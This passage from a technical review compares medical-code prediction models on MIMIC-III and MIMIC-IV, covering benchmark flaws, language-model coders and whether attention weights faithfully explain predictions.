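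For the top-50 setting, Mullenbach and colleagues cut the training set to 8,067 summaries, with an average of 5.7 codes each, to match the size used in an earlier study. About 94% of MIMIC-III stays have at least one of the 50 codes, according to Gan and colleagues, so the cut left out tens of thousands of usable summaries.

| Model | Full: micro-F1 | Full: macro-F1 | Full: precision@8 | Top-50: micro-F1 | Top-50: macro-F1 | Top-50: precision@5 |
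|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts | 27.2 | 1.1 | 54.2 | 53.3 | 47.7 | 54.6 |
| Convolutional network, max-pooling (CNN) | 41.9 | 4.2 | 58.1 | 62.5 | 57.6 | 62.0 |
| Recurrent network (Bi-GRU) | 41.7 | 3.8 | 58.5 | 54.9 | 48.4 | 59.1 |
| CAML | 53.9 | 8.8 | 70.9 | 61.4 | 53.2 | 60.9 |
| DR-CAML | 52.9 | 8.6 | 69.0 | 63.3 | 57.6 | 61.8 |

In the full setting, CAML's micro-F1 was 12 points higher than the CNN's. CAML's macro-F1 was low, but higher than the 5.2 of the hypothetical system that is perfect on 500 codes, so CAML must have predicted some of the less common codes correctly. It scored higher on procedures (60.9) than on diagnoses (52.4).

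On the 50 most frequent codes, the plain CNN scored slightly higher than CAML on micro-F1 and precision@5, and clearly higher on macro-F1. Mullenbach and colleagues had reused the hyperparameters they found for the full set of codes and adjusted only the learning rate. They suspected that the ten-word filters made CAML too large for the smaller dataset, and expected a new hyperparameter search to improve it.

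### LAAT and PLM-ICD

Later models scored higher on the same MIMIC-III split. *NoteContrast* (2024) lists the all-code results for JointLAAT and PLM-ICD, and OpenCodePapers' *medical code prediction on mimic iii*, a public list of published results, includes the all-code results for LAAT.

| Model | Year | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Precision@8 | Precision@15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | 2018 | 53.9 | 8.8 | 70.9 | 56.1 |
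| LAAT | 2020 | 57.5 | 9.9 | 73.8 | 59.1 |
| JointLAAT | 2020 | 57.5 | 10.7 | 73.5 | 59.0 |
| PLM-ICD | 2022 | 59.8 | 10.4 | 77.1 | 61.3 |

On average, about six of PLM-ICD's eight most probable codes were among those billed. The pretrained encoder improved micro-F1 and precision, but JointLAAT, which uses the code hierarchy, still had the highest macro-F1. The differences in macro-F1 are small, and researchers soon changed how they computed it.

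### The 2023 replication

Such a table can rank the designs only if each group tuned its model equally well and measured it in the same way. Edin, Junge and colleagues checked this in *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (2023) by retraining six models under identical conditions. They found that several models had underperformed because of weak configurations, poorly sampled splits and insufficient evaluation.

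Gan and colleagues report that most models in the replication scored significantly worse with an untuned threshold. Edin and colleagues therefore picked the threshold that gave each model its best micro-F1 on the validation data.

Counts by Nguyen and colleagues show that the split was also poor. The test summaries in the 2018 split average 1,731 words and 17.4 codes, compared with 1,434 words and 15.7 codes for the training summaries. About 230 codes never occur in the training set, so CAML could not learn them. Only 4,085 of the 8,922 codes occur in the test set.

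That last figure probably accounts for most of the error that Edin and colleagues found in macro-F1. In the illustration from 2018, the system that is perfect on 500 codes gets a macro-F1 of 5.2, close to 500 divided by 8,922. The average must therefore have included all 8,922 codes, with a zero for each one that had no test case, like the fourth code in the worked example. Under that rule, even a perfect model could score only about 46. Dividing by 4,085 instead raises any score by a factor of 2.2, which is close to the doubling that Edin and colleagues got from their correction.

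Edin and colleagues also drew new "clean" splits. They removed every code with fewer than ten training examples and used stratified sampling, which spreads each remaining code across the training and test sets in similar proportions. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the clean full setting leaves out the rarest codes, which are the hardest to predict. Fewer than half the MIMIC-III codes occur at least ten times.

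In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) later retrained the same six models on the clean splits with the tuned settings from the replication. The next table combines their MIMIC-III scores with the replication's MIMIC-IV scores. MultiResCNN is a convolutional model with several window sizes and CAML's attention layer.

| Model | MIMIC-III: micro / macro | MIMIC-IV, ICD-9: micro / macro | MIMIC-IV, ICD-10: micro / macro |
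|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 44.2 / 8.8 | 52.4 / 12.6 | 47.2 / 8.0 |
| Bi-GRU | 45.3 / 9.4 | 55.5 / 16.6 | 50.1 / 10.6 |
| CAML | 50.9 / 18.0 | 58.6 / 19.3 | 55.4 / 16.0 |
| MultiResCNN | 53.4 / 15.3 | 60.4 / 27.7 | 56.9 / 21.1 |
| LAAT | 54.6 / 20.7 | 61.7 / 26.4 | 57.9 / 20.3 |
| PLM-ICD | 59.7 / 28.3 | 62.6 / 29.8 | 58.5 / 21.1 |

The models rank in the same order on micro-F1 in all three columns, with PLM-ICD first and the two models without attention last. The macro-F1 ranking is less stable. PLM-ICD leads LAAT by almost eight points on MIMIC-III but is level with MultiResCNN on ICD-10. The newer models are close together on MIMIC-IV, where PLM-ICD's micro-F1 lead over LAAT shrinks to less than a point.

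Wang and colleagues also trained these models on the ICD-10 data. PLM-ICD had a micro-F1 of 58.5 in the replication and 59.6 in their later study, while LAAT had 57.9 and 56.4. Unlike the replication, the later study kept the punctuation in the text. Retraining a model on the same split with almost the same procedure can evidently change micro-F1 by 1.5 points, which is more than the improvement many papers report.

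The replication also tested the common beliefs that models do badly on rare codes and on long documents. All the models did badly on rare codes, but document length had a negligible effect. Gan and colleagues likewise report that cutting the text from 4,000 words to 2,500 made little difference. Huang and colleagues saw LAAT do worse when they cut its input much further, to 512 words.

### How much attention adds

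The repeated experiments also give a better estimate than the 2018 results alone of how much label-wise attention contributes to the scores. CAML and the CNN use the same type of encoder, so the gap between their scores is the closest available measure of that contribution.

| Setting | Data | CNN micro-F1 | CAML micro-F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | MIMIC-III, 2018 split | 41.9 | 53.9 | +12.0 |
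| Full | MIMIC-III, clean split | 44.2 | 50.9 | +6.7 |
| Full | MIMIC-IV, ICD-9 | 52.4 | 58.6 | +6.2 |
| Full | MIMIC-IV, ICD-10 | 47.2 | 55.4 | +8.2 |
| Top-50 | MIMIC-III, 2018 split | 62.5 | 61.4 | −1.1 |
| Top-50 | MIMIC-III, clean split | 62.5 | 54.5 | −8.0 |
| Top-50 | MIMIC-IV, ICD-10 | 70.7 | 69.4 | −1.3 |

With all codes, attention adds six to eight points when both models are tuned, about half the original gain. The clean splits also have fewer codes, which may have helped the CNN. With the 50 most frequent codes, the CNN scored higher in every comparison, including on MIMIC-IV, which has far more training summaries. The small 2018 training set therefore cannot be the whole reason for the CNN's lead.

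The pattern is nearly the same with a recurrent encoder. In the ICD-10 experiments by Wang and colleagues, the Bi-GRU, which has no label-wise attention, scored 48.3 with all codes and LAAT scored 56.4. With the 50 most frequent codes, the gap was 0.7 points, 71.1 against 71.8.

Gan and colleagues warn against ranking models by top-50 results for this reason. When they ranked the six replicated models by another score, macro AUC-ROC, CAML was second from last with 50 codes, behind the CNN, but the CNN was last with all codes. Of the 25 coding studies they list, eight reported only top-50 results, and four more reported both settings but emphasized the top-50 ones.

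### The separate MIMIC-IV-ICD benchmark

In the same month as the replication, April 2023, Nguyen and colleagues released their own benchmark, built from the same MIMIC-IV stays. They split the stays by patient, much as Mullenbach and colleagues had done, but kept the rare codes. The ICD-9 version has 188,533 training summaries and the ICD-10 version 110,442. Their top-50 sets are also large, with 170,664 and 104,077 training summaries, because they did not cut them to match an earlier study. They ran five models, including MSMN, which represents each code by several synonyms of its name. The micro-F1 scores were:

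| Model | ICD-9, full | ICD-9, top-50 | ICD-10, full | ICD-10, top-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | 57.28 | 69.23 | 52.67 | 67.56 |
| LAAT | 60.31 | 74.46 | 55.40 | 72.56 |
| JointLAAT | 60.37 | 74.33 | 55.89 | 72.85 |
| MSMN | 61.15 | 75.78 | 55.91 | 74.15 |
| PLM-ICD | 62.45 | 75.46 | 56.95 | 73.27 |

The best model again differed between settings, with PLM-ICD scoring highest on all codes and MSMN on the 50 most frequent. For both ICD versions, the best micro-F1 is 13 to 17 points higher on the top 50 codes than on all codes.

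The two benchmarks agree closely on micro-F1 but not on macro-F1. PLM-ICD's micro-F1 on ICD-10 is 56.95 here and 58.5 in the replication, but its macro-F1 is 4.90 here and 21.1 in the replication. The model and the hospital are the same, and the main difference is the list of codes. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, 18,483 of the 26,096 ICD-10 codes appear ten times or fewer, and only 626 appear more than 500 times. Macro-F1 is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the code list.

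Nguyen and colleagues also compared MSMN and PLM-ICD on codes of different frequency. On ICD-9, PLM-ICD was better in every group except codes with ten examples or fewer, where MSMN was slightly better. They suggest that PLM-ICD's pretrained encoder helps when a code has enough examples to learn from, while MSMN's synonyms help match a code's meaning to the text when it has few.

"Top 50" no longer refers to a single benchmark. *ShifaMind* (2026) describes a model tested on a newer release of MIMIC-IV. Its top-50 list replaces some of the most frequent codes with the next most frequent "clinically grounded" ones, namely low potassium, high potassium and a raised white blood cell count. Its 113,918 stays are split at random into new training and test sets. Its micro-F1 is therefore not comparable with any of the figures above.

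### Language models that write the codes

Since about 2023, researchers have also used large language models to generate the codes as text from the note, rather than scoring a fixed list as the classifiers above do. Most early attempts performed poorly, producing many invalid or invented codes.

Wang and colleagues tested how much of the failure came from relying on prompts alone. They used two small open models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion, on the clean splits. They ran each one in several ways:

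- With prompting, the model received instructions and, in some versions, worked examples, but no further training.
- With supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model on notes paired with the hospital's code lists.
- With reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model wrote several code lists for the same note. A program computed the F1 of each list, and training made the lists that scored above the group's average more likely.
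- In a last variant, they added hints to some of the training prompts, naming codes the model had missed earlier. The model received no hints at test time.

The table shows micro-F1 for the larger Qwen model, with PLM-ICD for comparison.

| Method | MIMIC-III, top-50 | MIMIC-III, full | MIMIC-IV ICD-10, top-50 | MIMIC-IV ICD-10, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | 18.2 | 5.7 | 11.7 | 3.0 |
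| Fine-tuning | 72.6 | 45.8 | 73.0 | 52.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.6 | 56.5 | 73.6 | 58.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 73.5 | 56.6 | 73.4 | 58.7 |
| PLM-ICD | 68.1 | 59.7 | 73.5 | 59.6 |

The language model was nearly useless at coding before training and good at it afterward. With 50 codes, it beat PLM-ICD on MIMIC-III and matched it on MIMIC-IV. With all codes, it trailed by about three points on MIMIC-III and one on MIMIC-IV. The gap in macro-F1 was wider, at 20.0 against 28.3 on MIMIC-III and 21.2 against 23.7 on MIMIC-IV. Wang and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a language model has to generate a rare code itself and may omit it even when the note contains the evidence, while a classifier scores every code and uses a threshold to control how many it predicts.

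They only had enough computing power for these two small models, and much larger ones existed by then. The poor prompting scores in particular may be a weak guide to how the strongest models of 2026 would perform.

*Beyond ICD Codes* uses the same splits and introduces SemICD. An ICD code is an arbitrary string to a language model, so SemICD has the model write a semantic identifier, a substitute label meant to reflect what the code means. A program then converts the label back into the ICD code. With Gemma3, a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised micro-F1 from 54.08 to 56.58 on MIMIC-III and from 57.14 to 58.87 on MIMIC-IV. These scores are almost the same as those Wang and colleagues obtained with reinforcement learning. They are still below PLM-ICD's 59.7 and 59.6, although on MIMIC-IV the gap to PLM-ICD is smaller than the variation between two runs of the same recipe. SemICD's macro-F1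 stayed below 12 on both datasets.

Singh, Torres and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Constrained Policy Learning for Extreme Clinical Code Prediction*, report a clear win for a language model, Qwen3, that works down the ICD-10 tree. A program lists the chapters, the model selects those the note supports, the program lists the subdivisions of the selected chapters, and so on for five to seven levels until the model reaches billable codes. The program rejects anything not on the current list, so the model cannot invent a code. They trained the model on the correct paths for each note, which they worked out from the hospital's codes.

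The best version of their model scored a micro-F1 of 70.9 on the 50 most common diagnosis codes and 52.7 on all 15,761. LAAT scored 69.5 and 48.3. PLM-ICD scored 69.1 on the 50 codes but only 19.6 on all of them, and CAML did about as badly.

Those last scores are a result of the training data, since Singh and colleagues trained the classifiers on only 2,000 of their 122,197 available notes. With 110,442 training notes, PLM-ICD scored 56.95 in the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues. The comparison with LAAT is also uneven, because the best language model was trained on 5,000 notes. The version trained on 2,000 scored 47.8, slightly less than LAAT.

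With the same amount of data, though, the language model did much better on rare codes, with a macro-F1 of 21.7 against 9.9 for LAAT. Its pretraining text probably included the names of many rare diseases, and the tree lets it learn about a whole branch from any code in it. That could matter to a hospital with few coded records, but the results do not show that the method would beat PLM-ICD at a hospital with a hundred thousand of them.

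Agentic systems, in which a language model takes several steps and uses tools such as code tables, are harder to compare. *LearnActCoder* (2026) reports that the basic version of one such system scored 46.70 on 500 MIMIC-III notes and 40.98 on 500 MIMIC-IV notes. These scores average the F1 of each note, whereas micro-F1 pools the counts and gives more weight to notes with many codes. The samples also differ from the standard test sets, and *LearnActCoder* warns against ranking the system by these numbers. The system does show progress in avoiding invented codes, since 99.86% of the ICD-10 codes it predicted on MIMIC-IV were in the reference tables.

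As of late 2026, classifiers with label-wise attention still scored at least as well as the language models tested on the same full splits, and better on MIMIC-III. Hospitals that want the best score on all codes therefore still have a reason to use these classifiers and to care whether their highlights can be trusted.

### Errors in the reference codes

Every score above measures agreement with the codes on the hospital's bill, so missing codes distort it. Searle and colleagues estimate under-coding of up to 35%. At that rate, if 100 patients in a test set had a condition, the hospital would have coded only 65 of them. A model that found all 100 would have 65 true positives and 35 false positives, so its F1 for that code would be 130 / 165, or 78.8. A model that reproduced the coder's omissions would score 100. The training data have the same gaps, so a classifier may learn some of those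 omissions, which would raise its score.

Hospitals also sometimes assign codes that the note doesn't support. Singh and colleagues show a test note to which the hospital assigned two of the top-50 codes, for hypertension and for hyperlipidemia (high blood fats). The note mentions hypertension but contains nothing about blood fats. The model found the first code and missed the second, which the benchmark counted as a false negative. A model that had guessed hyperlipidemia because it often accompanies hypertension would have scored higher.

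Nobody knows what score a model that read the notes perfectly would get, because nobody has measured how often each kind of error occurs across all codes. Small gains at the top of a ranking are therefore hard to interpret, since a model may have become better at reading notes or at imitating one billing department's coding.

*A Unified Review of Deep Learning for Automated Medical Coding* (2022) raises the second worry about leaderboards, that MIMIC-III contains only English notes and reflects US coding practice up to 2012. MIMIC-IV comes from the same hospital, so none of these benchmarks measures how a model does on notes from elsewhere. The patients are also unusually ill, and many codes common in ordinary care are rare or missing. Gan and colleagues calculate that MIMIC-III covers about half of the ICD-9 codes, and the ICD-10 part of MIMIC-IV covers under 19% of the ICD-10 codes. They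 expect coding for outpatient visits, which neither dataset covers, to be easier to automate.

### What coders would need from a score

Gan and colleagues argue that the usual measures make it hard to compare a model with a human coder. Studies of human coders often report the exact match rate, the share of stays for which the whole list of codes is right. One UK study of 50 hospital episodes found a rate of 54%, and another UK hospital averaged 67.5% over four months. None of the six models in the 2023 replication exceeded 1.1% on any of the three clean datasets.

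The comparison exaggerates the gap, because MIMIC stays have so many codes. A coder with an independent 90% chance of getting each of 16 codes right would get the whole list right for only 19% of stays. But the measure does reflect what happens in practice, because if one code is wrong, someone has to read the note again to find it.

Gan and colleagues also computed the Jaccard score, which is the number of codes that the predicted and billed lists share, divided by the number of distinct codes on the two lists combined. PLM-ICD scored between 42 and 47 on the three datasets, and between 51 and 55 when only the first three digits of each code had to match. The researchers compared these scores with the UK coders' median accuracy of about 83% and concluded that PLM-ICD is at best half as good as an average coder.

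That conclusion is too precise for the evidence. The UK studies defined accuracy in different ways, and most counted a code as correct if its first four digits matched. The coders also worked on different patients' notes than the models did. The models are probably well behind human coders, but nobody has given the same notes to both and had experts judge the results.

The AUC-ROC, another common score, has the opposite fault of making results look too good. It is the chance that a randomly chosen summary with the code gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen summary without it. Suppose a code applies to 10 of 10,000 summaries, and the model ranks 100 wrong summaries above all ten right ones. The AUC-ROC is 99%, but a coder working down the list would reject 100 suggestions before reaching a correct one. PLM-ICD's macro AUC-ROC is above 95% on all three clean datasets, while its mean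 average precision, which falls when wrong summaries rank high, is below 70%. Gan and colleagues recommend reporting both scores.

They list other things the scores leave out. The order of the codes matters, because the first one usually has the most influence on the payment group, and US guidelines require an underlying disease to come before its manifestations. Some errors are also more serious than others, yet a single threshold treats every code alike. The top-50 setting would be inadequate even if it were much larger, because the 800 most common codes include every code assigned in only about 20% of MIMIC-III stays.

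Since full automation looks distant on these data, Gan and colleagues suggest using the models to support coders. A program could group suggestions by category, or hand over only the stays that it codes reliably. It could also check a finished list and flag codes that the coder seems to have missed. Gan and colleagues argue that a model would be good enough for this audit if its most confident code were right 95% of the time. The most useful suggestions would be codes wrongly missing from the bill, but the MIMIC benchmarks count these as mistakes.

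## What the model's equations allow an attention weight to say

Mullenbach and colleagues presented the words with the largest attention weight as the text "most influential in the prediction" of a code. Simple algebra on their model's equations is enough to work out limits on how far that can be true.

### Splitting the logit by position

In CAML, the logit of code l is βₗ · vₗ + bₗ, where the summary vₗ is the weighted sum of the hidden vectors. Multiplying out the dot product gives

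logitₗ = bₗ + Σₙ αₗₙ (βₗ · hₙ)

Each position in the note adds exactly αₗₙ(βₗ · hₙ) to the logit, where αₗₙ is the attention weight and βₗ · hₙ is a number we can call the position's value for the code. The weight lies between 0 and 1, but the value can have any size and either sign, and a highlight based on the weights leaves the value out.

The three-position note from the earlier example had weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If training had produced β = (0, 2) instead of (1, 1), and b = 0 instead of −1, these weights would be the same, because they depend only on u and the hidden vectors.

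| Position | Hidden vector | Weight | Value, β = (1, 1) | Term | Value, β = (0, 2) | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 0.67 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.24 | 2 | 0.49 | 2 | 0.49 |
| Sum | | 1 | | 1.91 | | 0.67 |

With the new β, the probability is 0.66 and the model still predicts the code. Position 1 has 67% of the attention but contributes nothing to the sum, while position 3 has 24% and contributes about 73% of it. A program that highlights the largest weight would mark position 1 in both cases.

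A value can also be negative, in which case its term counts against the code. With β = (−1, 2), position 1 has a value of −2 and a term of −1.33, the largest of the three in magnitude. A phrase like "no evidence of pneumonia" could plausibly get such a term, because it is highly relevant to the pneumonia code. If other passages outweighed it, the model would predict pneumonia and the screen would highlight the strongest evidence against that prediction.

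Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analyzed the same problem for a small transformer with one attention layer. They compared its weights with LIME, a method that removes random sets of words from a text and fits a linear formula to the resulting predictions. The leading term of LIME's scores is the product of weight and value. If the output layer maps a token's vector to zero, the token's weight has no effect on this term, however large it is. In one example, a model that classifies opinions gave its largest weight to the word "popular", which none of the other methods ranked first.

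The split applies beyond CAML. LAAT and PLM-CA compute the weights differently but still use them to average vectors. For LAAT and PLM-ICD the split is exact, with one value per position and code. HLAN has a recurrent network between its two attention layers, so its logit does not split this way.

PLM-CA's layernorm step divides the summary by the spread of its entries. Every position affects that spread, so the terms add up exactly only if one treats the spread as fixed. All codes also share one output vector, so a token has the same value for every code, apart from the rescaling. A token with a negative value therefore counts against every code that gives it weight. This makes the weights more informative for comparing codes than in CAML, but for a single code they still leave out the token's value.

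### Rejected codes have highlights too

The softmax makes the weights for each code sum to 1, whether or not the code applies. If b were −8 in the original example, the probability would fall from 0.71 to 0.002, but the weights would not change. In a real note for a patient who came in with a broken hip, CAML's weights for "Foreign body in main bronchus" would still sum to 1, and some passage would have to receive the largest weight.

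The softmax also discards how well the text matched the code overall, because it depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2, 0 and 1 give the same weights as scores of −8, −10 and −9, although the second set could mean that nothing in the note matches the code's attention vector. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, found an example in a model that classifies film reviews. All three words in the text "is this progress" had negative scores, and "progress" received the largest weight because its score was the least negative. Sun and Lu argue that a word's score before the softmax measures its importance better than its weight does.

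Coding software would normally show highlights only for predicted codes, which hides most of the problem. But some predicted codes are wrong, and those get highlights too. Methods that mark a fixed amount of text make this worse. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* describes extracting the top N tokens by weight, or the top few percent. Either rule marks as much text for a code with no support in the note as for a well-documented one.

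### Different weights, same probability

In the original example, with β = (1, 1), positions 1 and 3 both have a value of 2. Swapping their weights gives 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The sum is still 1.91 and the probability is still 0.71, but the highlight moves from position 1 to position 3. In general, if sᵢ and sⱼ are the values of two positions, swapping their weights changes the logit by

(αᵢ − αⱼ)(sⱼ − sᵢ)

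The change is zero when the two values are equal and small when they are close. A discharge summary that names the same disease five times may well have several positions with similar values.

For a given code and fixed hidden vectors, new weights leave the prediction unchanged if they sum to 1 and the terms add up to the same total. The average training note for CAML has 1,485 tokens, each with its own weight, so these two equations leave 1,483 independent ways to change the weights without changing the probability, apart from the rule that no weight can be negative. The other 8,921 codes add no constraints, because each has its own weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, point out that this freedom is greatest when the output is a single number, and give the example of film reviews with an average of 179 tokens. Label-wise attention also produces a single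 number for each code, from a text about eight times as long.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, took the existence of such alternatives as evidence against attention-based explanations, which started a long dispute about what the alternatives prove. One of Wiegreffe and Pinter's replies was that a trained model's weights are not set freely for each note, because a component learned with the rest of the network computes them. In CAML, that component is the vector uₗ, whose 50 numbers are the same for every note. The weights of an average note could otherwise vary in 1,484 dimensions, but uₗ limits them to at most 50.

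In the toy example, changing u from (1, 0) to (2, 3) produces exactly the swapped weights. But the new u also applies to all other notes. On a second note with hidden vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2), it would raise the probability from 0.57 to 0.73. Finding another u that gives the same predictions on tens of thousands of notes is much harder than finding other weights that fit one note. It is easier to find one if the encoder and β can also change, as they do when researchers retrain the model from a new seed.

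Training also tends to give large weights to words with large values. Sun and Lu used the same split for a two-class classifier and tracked how each training step changes a word's score and value. If the classes are balanced and each hidden vector depends on a single word, words that occur mostly in one class tend to end up with high scores and values far from zero, while words equally common in both classes stay near zero on both. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) proves a related result for another one-layer model, in which training makes attention select the tokens that correlate most with the labels.

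The tendency can fail. Attention layers often divide the scores by a constant before the softmax. When Sun and Lu raised this constant from 10 to 100, words typical of positive film reviews ended up with lower scores than neutral words. Accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 81.2%, because the values were enough to classify the reviews. Their assumptions also don't fit ICD coding, because most codes apply to very few notes and the encoders mix words together.

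Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, tested whether the hidden vectors with the largest weights carry the most information about the model's output. Their tasks included two from MIMIC-III, one on diabetes and one on types of anemia. A recurrent encoder with additive attention did consistently well, and dot-product attention did worse. Their experiments used attention without a query, which makes additive attention the same as LAAT's layer for a single code and dot-product attention the same as CAML's, so the result favors LAAT's design. But the result is an average over many texts, and the ranking became unreliable where weights were nearly equal. Wen and colleagues also chose to rank hidden vectors rather than words.

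### What a highlighted position contains

A highlighting program colors the word at position n according to the weight of the hidden vector at position n. This is accurate only if the vector mainly represents that word, but encoders are designed to add information from the surrounding text.

Each of CAML's hidden vectors depends on ten words, but Mullenbach and colleagues highlighted only four, to imitate the length of phrase a human reader would pick. At least six of the ten words are therefore not highlighted. The decisive word may be one of them, although a reviewer would probably still see it in the surrounding text.

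The mixing extends much further in later models, across the entire note in LAAT and a whole segment in a transformer. Newer models still split the note into segments. In *Enhancing Rare Codes via Probability-Biased Directed Graph Attention for Long-Tail ICD Coding* (2025), for example, each code has its own weights over the token vectors of each segment.

This is one way the invented pneumonia case from the start could arise. The encoder could add information about the two antibiotics to the hidden vector of the word "pneumonia". The attention layer would then give that vector a large weight, and the program would highlight "concern for pneumonia", although the antibiotics had raised the probability. Deleting "pneumonia" would change little if the encoder had stored the same information at other positions, such as a comma or a full stop.

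Edin and colleagues found that attention often ranked punctuation highly. They suspect that the encoder in their models similarly keeps information about the context in tokens that mean little themselves, but they did not test this directly. The training loss depends only on the final probabilities, so it does not reward the model for storing information about a drug at the position of the drug's name.

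The effect also appears in the mathematics of gradients. A gradient measures how quickly the output changes as a word's embedding changes. With the attention weights held fixed, the effect of word t on the logit is

Σₙ αₙ (β · ∂hₙ/∂xₜ)

where ∂hₙ/∂xₜ is the rate at which the hidden vector at position n changes with the embedding of word t. If the encoder does not mix words, only the term for n = t remains, and the word's influence is proportional to its own weight. In a recurrent network or a transformer, word t can also act through other positions, and its own weight gives no information about those routes.

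Jain and Wallace measured how closely the ranking of words by attention weight matched their ranking by gradient, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For discharge summaries labeled for diabetes, agreement was about 0.4 to 0.5 with a recurrent encoder and 0.68 with an encoder that processes each word separately. For anemia, the figures were about 0.4 and 0.81. They attributed the lower agreement to the recurrent encoder mixing information across words. The formula is consistent with this explanation, but some of the agreement in the simpler model is automatic, because the weight is a factor in the gradient.

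### Multiplying the weight by the value

A program could rank positions by the whole term αₗₙ (βₗ · hₙ) instead of the weight αₗₙ alone. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model already has all three quantities.

Showing these terms would fix the first problem. With β = (0, 2), position 3 would rank first and position 1 last, and a negative term could appear in another color as evidence against the code. Showing the terms would also help with rejected codes if the screen also showed the constant b. In the example with b = −8, the terms add up to 1.91, and a reviewer could see that this is far below the 8 needed for a probability of 0.5.

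A related method uses the length of each vector instead of its value. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) applied it to the attention layers inside BERT, multiplying each weight by the length of the corresponding vector after the layer has transformed it. BERT gives very large weights to a marker that separates two passages, but the marker's vectors are short where the weights are large, so it contributes little. The correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for this marker and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. In a German-to-English translation model, this product also matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights alone did.

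Length is a poor substitute for the value in the last layer of a coding model, because it has no sign and ignores the code's output vector. In the example with β = (0, 2), multiplying weight by length gives 1.33, 0.09 and 0.35, so position 1 would still come first. Length is a reasonable choice inside BERT, where there is no single output vector to compare with, but a label-wise layer has βₗ and can use it directly.

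The product does not solve the problem of alternative weights. After the swap in the original example, the terms are 0.49, 0.09 and 1.33, and the top position changes as it did for the weights.

An attention weight also does not predict how the code's probability changes when a passage is deleted. In the case with β = (0, 2), suppose position 1 is deleted and the other two hidden vectors stay the same. The remaining weights grow to 0.27 and 0.73, both positions have a value of 2, and the probability rises from 0.66 to 0.88. Position 1 added nothing to the logit, but its weight reduced the weights on the positions that supported the code. Deleting a position lowers the logit only if its value is above the weighted average.

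*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) proposes a check for errors of this kind. The test replaces the top-ranked token and records a violation if the model's confidence moves in the opposite direction from what the explanation implies. An attention weight is always positive, so it implies that confidence should fall when the token is replaced. With deletion instead of replacement, the attention highlight on position 1 fails the test.

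The product also doesn't account for context mixing. If the encoder stored information about the antibiotics in the hidden vector at a full stop, the full stop would have the largest term. That term would describe the hidden vector correctly, but crediting the drug names would require tracing the information back through the encoder, which has one layer of filters spanning ten words in CAML and many transformer layers in PLM-ICD. The simplest way to trace it through a transformer is to multiply together the attention weights of all the layers, but this performed poorly when Edin and colleagues tried it on PLM-CA.

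## Experiments that change the attention weights

The equations allow a coding model to reach the same probability with very different attention weights, but they can't be used to determine how often that happens in a trained model. In 2019, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights in trained networks and recorded the effect on the predictions. They listed the CAML paper by Mullenbach and colleagues among the works that present attention as interpretable, and two of their tasks used MIMIC-III discharge summaries. Wiegreffe, who also co-authored the CAML paper, published a reply with Pinter the same year.

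### Two yes-or-no tasks from MIMIC-III

In the diabetes task, the model predicts whether the hospital assigned the ICD-9 code for diabetes. In the anemia task, every patient has anemia and the model classifies it as acute or chronic.

| | Diabetes | Anemia |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per summary | 1,858 | 2,188 |
| Training summaries | 6,381 without, 1,353 with | 1,847 acute, 3,251 chronic |
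| Test summaries | 1,295 without, 319 with | 460 acute, 802 chronic |
| F1 of the trained model | 79 | 92 |

The F1 scores are for the summaries with diabetes and those with chronic anemia. A weak model can get a high anemia score, because a program that always answered "chronic" would score 78. One that always answered "diabetes" would score only 33.

The model is a bidirectional LSTM with one attention layer, similar to LAAT with a single code. Each note therefore has one set of weights, which the model uses for both "yes" and "no".

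### Agreement with other importance scores

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights show which words matter, they should rank the words much as other measures do. They compared the weights with the gradient and with the change in the output when one word is left out. They scored the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which depends on how many pairs of words are in the same order in both rankings. The table splits the gradient results from the previous section by class and adds the results for leaving words out.

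| Notes | Gradient, LSTM | Leaving words out, LSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diabetes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Acute anemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Chronic anemia | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

The averaging encoder processes each word separately. At a correlation of 0.38, attention and the gradient rank about 69% of word pairs in the same order, compared with about 90% at 0.81. Jain and Wallace say the agreement is better for notes from patients with diabetes, where a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis, but their averages for those notes are the lowest in the table.

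These correlations are only a rough guide to highlights, because a reviewer sees just the most heavily weighted words. In a note of 1,858 tokens, only about 1% of word pairs include one of the top ten. The other pairs measure the order of words that hardly matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise, but answer that the noise should also have lowered the agreement between the gradient and leaving words out. That agreement was higher than the agreement with attention by 0.2 or more on average.

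Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, used Pearson's correlation instead, because they considered Kendall's misleading for this reason. With the same kind of LSTM, the correlation between the attention weights and the gradient was 0.65 for diabetes and 0.63 for anemia. The correlation with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over a path from an empty input to the real one, was 0.55 and 0.43. By this measure the weights seem to agree better with the other scores, but they are still far from interchangeable with them.

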